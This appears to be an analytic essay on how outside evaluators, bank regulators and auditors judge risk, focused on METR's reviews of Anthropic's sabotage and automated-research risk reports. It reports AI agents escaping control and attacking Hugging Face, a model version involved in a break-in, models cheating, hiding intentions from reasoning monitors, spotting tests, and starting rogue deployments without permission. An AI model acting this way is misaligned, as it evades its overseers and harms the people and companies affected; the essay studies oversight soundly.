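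A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it. The supervisor examined whether the model was suitable, and the bank had to validate it every year after that. Many banks had more than 100 such models, which together had thousands of parameters. On paper, these checks were much stricter than those any AI developer faces today.

### What happened to the estimates

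Supervisors could not examine all the models at once, so for several years a bank would have some loans under the new system and others still waiting to move to it. The bank estimated the probability of default for all these loans, but an estimate affected how much capital it had to hold only if the supervisor had approved the model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They took loans from the German central bank's register, which covers debts of at least €1.5 million, and compared the estimates with what happened to the loans between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 had adopted the new system.

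| Loans from the 45 banks | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly loan records | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate, where known | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks slightly overestimated defaults when the estimates did not affect their capital requirements. When the estimates did affect them, the actual default rate was almost 50% higher than estimated, and defaults exceeded the estimates in all five years.

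Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, yet the estimates were still 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital. The approved models were better at distinguishing the companies that would default from those that would not, but their estimates were too low.

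The banks' estimates of default risk were furthest off where a low estimate reduced required capital the most. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average predicted default rate was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than banks with plenty did for the same company. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that, for the part of the loans without collateral, the banks would have needed €80.3 billion of capital if they had used actual default rates, 76 percent more than the €45.6 billion the rules required.

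They think the banks used the discretion that the rules allowed, and do not accuse them of fraud. In their view, the higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier. A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model underestimates a company's risk may offer it the best terms and win its business. An approved model would then do worse on the loans it helped the bank attract. Either explanation fits the finding that the error was larger for loans made just after the new rules than for those made just before. The banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing borrowers, which supervisors might have noticed.

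Supervisors had hundreds of models to check, mostly one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The study's evidence does not show whether they were naive or had come to favour the banks. Models written by the supervisors probably would not have solved the problem, according to the study, because banks would have adapted to those too. International regulators agreed in 2017 to limit how far a bank's own models could reduce its required capital. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), points to the advantages of simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and needs no risk model.

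### Effective challenge inside the bank

American supervisors also tried to improve how banks judged their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, covered models used for tasks ranging from setting prices to approving loans. Its main principle was "effective challenge", in which objective, well-informed people analyse a model critically and can get it changed. To do this, they need the right incentives and enough competence and influence.

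The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) states that reviewers should generally not have built the model, use it or have a stake in the review's outcome. They need to understand the mathematics and the business in which the bank will use the model, and they need explicit authority to challenge the developers and take their findings to more senior people. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by pointing to models it changed because of their reviews. If reviewers find a serious fault, the bank should either fix it before using the model or use the model only under very tight limits.

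Reviewers assess whether the theory behind the model is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with events from a period the developers did not use to build it. Banks must also document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it might fail. This is quite close to what Hubinger proposed for AI developers twelve years later.

The guidance also anticipated the German results by warning that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. But it relied on reviewers who were still the bank's employees, and a bank could give them impressive titles and ignore them. Someone independent of the bank had to check that this wasn't happening, which is partly why some supervisors work on site at the largest banks.

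In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but no longer expects banks to review every model at least once a year. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of its models makes the bank unsafe. For now, the guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", although these are probably the models that banks understand least. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

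### What carries over to AI

The criteria for effective challenge, which are competence, incentives and influence, are useful for assessing the reviewers inside an AI company. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has the competence, but its incentives are mixed and its influence is limited because it cannot stop a release. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that aircraft makers have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design.

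AI developers also risk repeating the mistake of applying old assumptions to a new system. MCAS looked like a modest addition to a familiar aircraft if one ignored how it would interact with a faulty sensor and a surprised pilot. Anthropic's reliance on evidence from earlier models is reasonable if the new model resembles them in the relevant ways. Whoever judges a developer's understanding should ask for a single, current description of the whole system, including its safeguards and the staff expected to respond when it misbehaves.

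The German study suggests that if a measure of understanding decided whether a developer could release its model, developers might gradually choose the methods and models that scored well, making the score less informative even if nobody cheated. Behn and colleagues could detect this kind of bias only because the same banks also made estimates that had no effect on their capital. Whoever judges an AI developer could similarly ask its researchers, in confidence, for their own estimates of the risk and compare them with the official report.

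But a bank's estimates are much easier to check than a developer's. Each yearly record shows whether a company defaulted, and the study had almost 300,000 of them. Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and the true figure is 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent if the developer were right and 90 percent if it were wrong (0.999¹⁰ and 0.99¹⁰). Ten years without one would therefore be very little help in deciding which figure was correct. A judge could check predictions about smaller and more common failures, but these might have different causes from a catastrophe. Even in banking, the estimates were proportionally worst for the loans that defaulted least often.

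Aviation has records, and its engineers also agree that a description of a flight-control system should include its inputs, the limits on what it can do and the effects of each failure, so the reviewers could say what was missing from the MCAS documents. No comparable list exists for a frontier model. Whoever is assessing the developer might read all of its documents, honestly written, and still not know what was missing. An aircraft design also stays in service for decades, which gives investigators time to learn from accidents, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

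The argument about staff applies better to AI. If the FAA could not certify aircraft without the manufacturers' engineers, a new AI agency would probably need the developers' researchers at least as much. The agency would still need enough experts of its own to recognise which questions it should not delegate. The FAA at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated that review to Boeing.

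## What have outside evaluators been able to establish?

Outside evaluators of frontier models see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they have nothing like the FAA's power to refuse to certify an aircraft. The fullest record of what they can achieve under these limits comes from METR, the non-profit that reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, but often for different reasons from Anthropic's.

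### October 2025: a mistake about training

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its report, a draft review by its own alignment stress-testing team, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had noticed when testing an early version of Opus 4.

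METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to quietly underperform, and that METR knew about any unusual abilities. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview was very unlikely to uncover something that only a few people knew.

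The checklist did uncover an honest mistake by Anthropic about how it had trained its own model. The company first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down, which would mislead anyone reading the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The mistake apparently came from miscommunication inside the company, which then revised parts of its report. METR did not need white-box access to uncover it.

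Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but changed nothing. An earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. METR's main remaining worry was that Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave without reasoning about it in words. Anthropic had penalised any cheating it detected during training, which might have taught the model to cheat more carefully. METR thought Anthropic overstated its evidence against this, but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to be very dangerous.

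### March 2026: grading the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It considered the removals reasonable and found they had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its claims, and the two grades often differed.

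| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's grade for the reasoning | Did METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
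| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place | Significant issues | Yes |

The assessment found no dangerous goals, but that would be weak evidence of their absence if the model could hide them. METR objected that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without closely analysing whether the model recognised them as tests. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more.

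Anthropic settled some of METR's objections privately, but one of its answers raised a new doubt. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and it told METR that these experiments were flawed and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

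METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone judging a model before its release will not have that evidence. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because an early version of Opus 4.6 was involved in a January break-in that Anthropic did not discover until August. METR's statement was still correct, since it referred to public use, but no major incidents were known partly because nobody had looked for them.

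### May 2026: the right conclusion without the evidence

Another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

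The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent. The result would have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent or at zero.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and four then indicated that they did not think the model met the threshold. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's title also named the threshold, and the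 label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but a model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could still speed up AI research enormously, even if people chose what to study.

METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. If it had relied on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and because no one had publicly reported the model doing so.

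A law would have to specify which of these findings counts. If it required only that the model be safe to use, METR's review would support Anthropic. But if it required the developer to show adequate understanding of the model, the same review would count against Anthropic, because METR was convinced by evidence other than an understanding of the model.

Anthropic had a general right to veto the review. METR accepted this as part of a pilot but hoped to remove it from later agreements. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey. METR began the official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished text on 27 April. By then Anthropic had assessed the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

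### Four companies and a silent exit

METR also tried examining whole companies instead of one company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

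METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. This conclusion is more informative than an assessment of one company's report, because METR chose the question and ran some of the tests itself.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and then left. METR sent each participant a private report and let it redact or anonymise its confidential information in the public one. METR noted these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that the public report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

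METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims does little harm, but a regulator would want those comparisons, and METR had a reason unrelated to the evidence to avoid them.

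### Six days at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI models that had escaped the company's control attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR describes its work as a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Three researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model. They read thousands of logs and used company laptops, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's later work at Anthropic.

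This investigation shows that an outsider would need access to the model, as well as logs, to check a developer's explanation of a failure, which was Hubinger's fallback requirement. Logs can show what the agents did and what they wrote at the time. Suppose the developer says that a model attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation. To test this, an investigator would want to run the model again with clearer evidence that the target was real and see whether it stopped. Without access to the model, the investigator can only judge whether the explanation fits the logs, and several explanations may fit equally well.

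The agreed questions also limited the investigation. They gave both sides a clear task, which was useful with only six days available, but they also gave OpenAI a say in what was investigated. The most revealing question might have been one that nobody thought of until they had read the logs.

### October 2026: low risk because the models were limited

The October review of Anthropic's August report, by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR, was less thorough than the earlier reviews. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

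The outside evaluators' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

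This last finding is a good reason to let an outsider read the unredacted report. Someone who read only the published version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and METR could correct that impression without revealing the examples.

The low rating rested on the model being too limited to cause a catastrophe, which someone can conclude without understanding why the model behaves as it does. That conclusion holds only until the model becomes more capable. The case would then need good evidence about the model's aims or the developer's safeguards, and METR found those parts of the case weak.

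### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei's September 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders much more to examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei asked every frontier company to take in a team of evaluators. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Evaluators could then study a model while the company was still making it, when a problem should be easier to trace.

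Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both supported the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But IT之家 reported that, as of mid-October, OpenAI had not published a plan for bringing in evaluators.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The company encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

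Most importantly, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may comment publicly on the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

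A company's power to block publication can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because it gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism. And the public would not learn about a review the company blocked. Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluator can disclose that they exist and object to them. But redactions about how models are built could cover much of what someone judging Anthropic's understanding of its models would want to discuss, depending on how narrowly Anthropic reads that category.

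Access alone will not be enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). An observer inside a company can notice a lot, but another evaluator cannot easily repeat an observation made in a meeting.

### November 2026: a threshold that the models may have crossed

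Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the result of its deepest look at Anthropic so far. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. The threshold is meant to alert people before the danger becomes serious, which it can't do if nobody notices that a model has crossed it.

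*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

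The public statement was technically consistent with the private estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure whether the true value was above or below 2. An auditor who checked only whether each published sentence was true might not have objected to it.

METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

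METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had announced for embedded evaluators. It explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

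Anthropic's reason is serious, because a report warning that AI research is speeding up would do harm if competitors learned from it how to accelerate their own. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts cannot see this evidence to check how METR weighed it, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

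### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges argued in a September essay, before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR does not deserve that trust as a check on Anthropic. Some of the essay's strongest evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

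Gyges objects that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's staff would know they could be removed whenever they considered a harsh finding.

METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from their staff, and Anthropic does not pay for the embedded team. METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Gyges replies that METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which would be expensive to buy. METR confirms that companies have provided this access, and says it uses the models for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free use for testing seems hard to avoid.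 Free use for METR's other work is more like a gift, which a company could withdraw.

Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits there is no proof. Even if this suspicion is wrong, AI safety has few funders and few experts, and many of them know one another. An evaluator with no ties to them would be more independent, but would probably know less about the models.

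METR's published findings are evidence against the suggestion that it simply protects Anthropic. It concluded that one report did not support the report's own conclusion, that monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that the models might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company would not choose to advertise such findings before a sale. But METR has never had to tell Anthropic that the overall risk was unacceptable. A friendly evaluator and a strict one might both have agreed that the risk was low so far, and the difference between them would show only when an unfavorable answer would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

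The objection about size is harder to answer. Six people cannot read millions of AI conversations and everything that thousands of employees write. But they can choose what to examine closely, and their requests can make the company look at its own records, as happened with the January break-in.

However careful and honest METR's evaluators are, Anthropic could still send them away. Doing so would bring bad publicity, but Anthropic might prefer that to delaying an important model. Only a law or an enforceable contract could give the evaluators a right to stay.

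### An argument about a model and an understanding of it

In its early reviews, METR graded whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. None of the grades measured how well Anthropic could explain its models. METR based the reviews on documents, answers from staff and its own tests of what the models could do, and did not report examining the models' internal activity.

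Several of METR's objections were about how well Anthropic understood its model. In March, METR rejected Anthropic's assumption that Opus 4.6 would be aligned because it was similar to the previous model. METR had seen confidential information about the changes in scale and training, and thought the changes were too large to support much confidence in that assumption. It asked for experiments showing that similar changes had not affected alignment in the past. It also pointed to cases where Opus 4.6 had cheated or otherwise misbehaved. Since Anthropic had not explored why this happened, METR was unsure whether the alignment assessment had found every problem. Hubinger's 2023 proposal was aimed at questions like this one.

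In its first review, METR also recommended that Anthropic predict more about a model's performance in advance, so that surprises would be noticed. In its March review, it criticised the shortage of falsifiable claims about long tasks. Correct predictions would be better evidence of understanding than a well-written report, although many would concern what a model can do rather than why it does it.

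The embedded team could go further, because it works alongside the researchers and could test their predictions and explanations directly. Anthropic's official aim for the team is more modest. It wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. If that succeeds, METR will be able to tell the public how much Anthropic knows about its models, but it will still have no agreed standard for deciding whether that is enough.

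## What do financial auditing and product certification teach about paid judges?

METR is unusual in taking no fees from the companies it examines. In accounting and product certification, a company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and can pick a different one next time. Anthropic already funds the evaluation work of the consulting firm Accenture. If a law required outside audits of frontier models, developers would probably pay for most of them.

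### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a client that is worth $20 million in future fees. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 50 percent chance that the client will leave, so honesty costs $10 million on average. If the auditor passes the client and someone later exposes this, the auditor loses $50 million in damages, fines and lost business. Passing is then cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but the formula is general:

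break-even chance of exposure = (chance of losing the client × value of the client) ÷ cost of exposure

A low result is good, because it means that even a small chance of exposure makes honesty the cheaper choice.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---:|
| None | 20% |
| The client also buys consulting, so it is worth $40 million | 40% |
| The client can rarely dismiss the auditor, so the chance of losing it is 5% | 2% |
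| Exposure costs $200 million | 5% |
| Exposure comes ten years later, and the auditor discounts future losses by 10% a year | 52% |

The last row matters for AI because a developer could misunderstand a model for a long time before anything went visibly wrong. A small audit firm also cannot lose $50 million if it owns less than that. An evaluator that charges nothing, such as METR, can still lose access to a developer's models.

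Many auditors would report a fault whatever the consequences for themselves. But clients can look for auditors who wouldn't, or for honest ones who happen to be lenient. Lenient auditors may therefore get more business, even if none of them is lenient for that reason.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States when its client Enron, an energy-trading company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated profits by using partnerships outside its own accounts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and earned money from them. Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million that October and filed for bankruptcy in December. More than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and $70 billion in wealth vanished, according to an opening statement at a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce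 Committee.

Andersen had noticed several of the problems. In 1997 it suggested corrections to Enron's accounts totalling nearly half of that year's profit, but dropped them as "immaterial", according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. In February 2001 its staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest. They kept Enron as a client, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year and that they could manage the risks, Fox News reported. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's deals, and Andersen took him off the account.

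In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, of which $27 million was for consulting. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that such sums had influenced the audit. He told a television interviewer that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron brought in a fraction of 1 percent of its fees, the magazine CFO reported. He was right about 2000, when Enron's fees were about half a percent of that total, and it made no sense for the firm as a whole to risk everything for one client.

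But the people at Arthur Andersen who dealt with Enron did not have the same stake as the firm. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, would have suffered badly from losing it, while most of the harm from exposure would fall on thousands of colleagues who had never worked on it. The calculation has to use the gains and losses of whoever makes the decision. The same problem would arise at an AI auditor if one manager's career depended on keeping one developer happy.

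Andersen's staff destroyed thousands of documents and emails after the firm learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating Enron's accounts. Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002, according to Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power*. That June, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its licences to practise. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then Andersen's reputation was beyond repair, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts.

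Andersen lost almost everything when it was exposed, and the prospect of this had not deterred it. It was also punished for destroying documents rather than for approving bad accounts. Its collapse left only four large accounting firms, so a government would now hesitate to destroy another. Even fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, so a threat to close one of them would be less believable still.

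### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced what an auditor could lose by upsetting a client, because it banned auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems and various other services. Auditors can still sell some services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. This committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee in place of the managers. The Act also requires the partner in charge to hand over the client after five years, so that one person's career depends less on one account.

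The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. The board registers the firms that may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Before the board existed, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

Congress did not change who pays auditors. It also rejected a proposal, supported by three former SEC chairmen, to make companies switch audit firms regularly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). When a partner's five years are up, the next partner comes from the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

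### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it, though the accounts may still have been correct. In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found such deficiencies in 23 percent (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

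*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for each of the largest firms, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives some of the earlier figures.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
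| The Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether Sarbanes-Oxley worked, because nobody measured audits this way before the board existed. The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are, not only on how good the audits are. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2022, though the quality of their work probably did not fall that much in two years.

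In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years, doubts the latest improvement. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been 14 to 17 percent. It fell to 8 percent, and Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved enormously in a single year, or the board or the SEC, which oversees it, may have removed findings that the inspectors proposed. Both bodies have the power to do so, and the law keeps the process secret. Kramer admits that the second explanation is speculation, but considers it less speculative than the idea that all four firms transformed themselves at once.

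The other evidence is mixed. Ernst & Young attributes its lower rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates also fell steeply at smaller American firms, so favours to the Big Four could not explain the whole change, although general leniency could. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators elsewhere found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. The board's chairman said in October that the board was trying to find out what had produced its results.

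In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate took that part out. The board still has its legal duty to inspect auditors and publish the results. However, the SEC has weakened it by replacing all but one of its members, cutting its budget and making it reduce its staff.

In 2025 the board brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Enron alone paid Andersen about three times that much in 2000. In 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. An auditor's chance of being caught for a bad audit depends on inspectors,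 and a government can weaken them without repealing any law.

### An experiment with random assignment

Sarbanes-Oxley applied to every public company at once, so there was no comparison group, but the study by Duflo and colleagues had one. They ran it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to cause serious pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report them to the state's pollution board.

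Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

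Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly selected about half and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days later.
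- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of reports falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 percent less likely.

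Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. Because the firms were the same, this is good evidence that the arrangement caused the difference. It also counts against a theory from psychology that auditors who are closely involved with a client cannot be impartial, whatever their incentives.

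The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits helped because the pollution board acted on them. It kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on reducing emissions.

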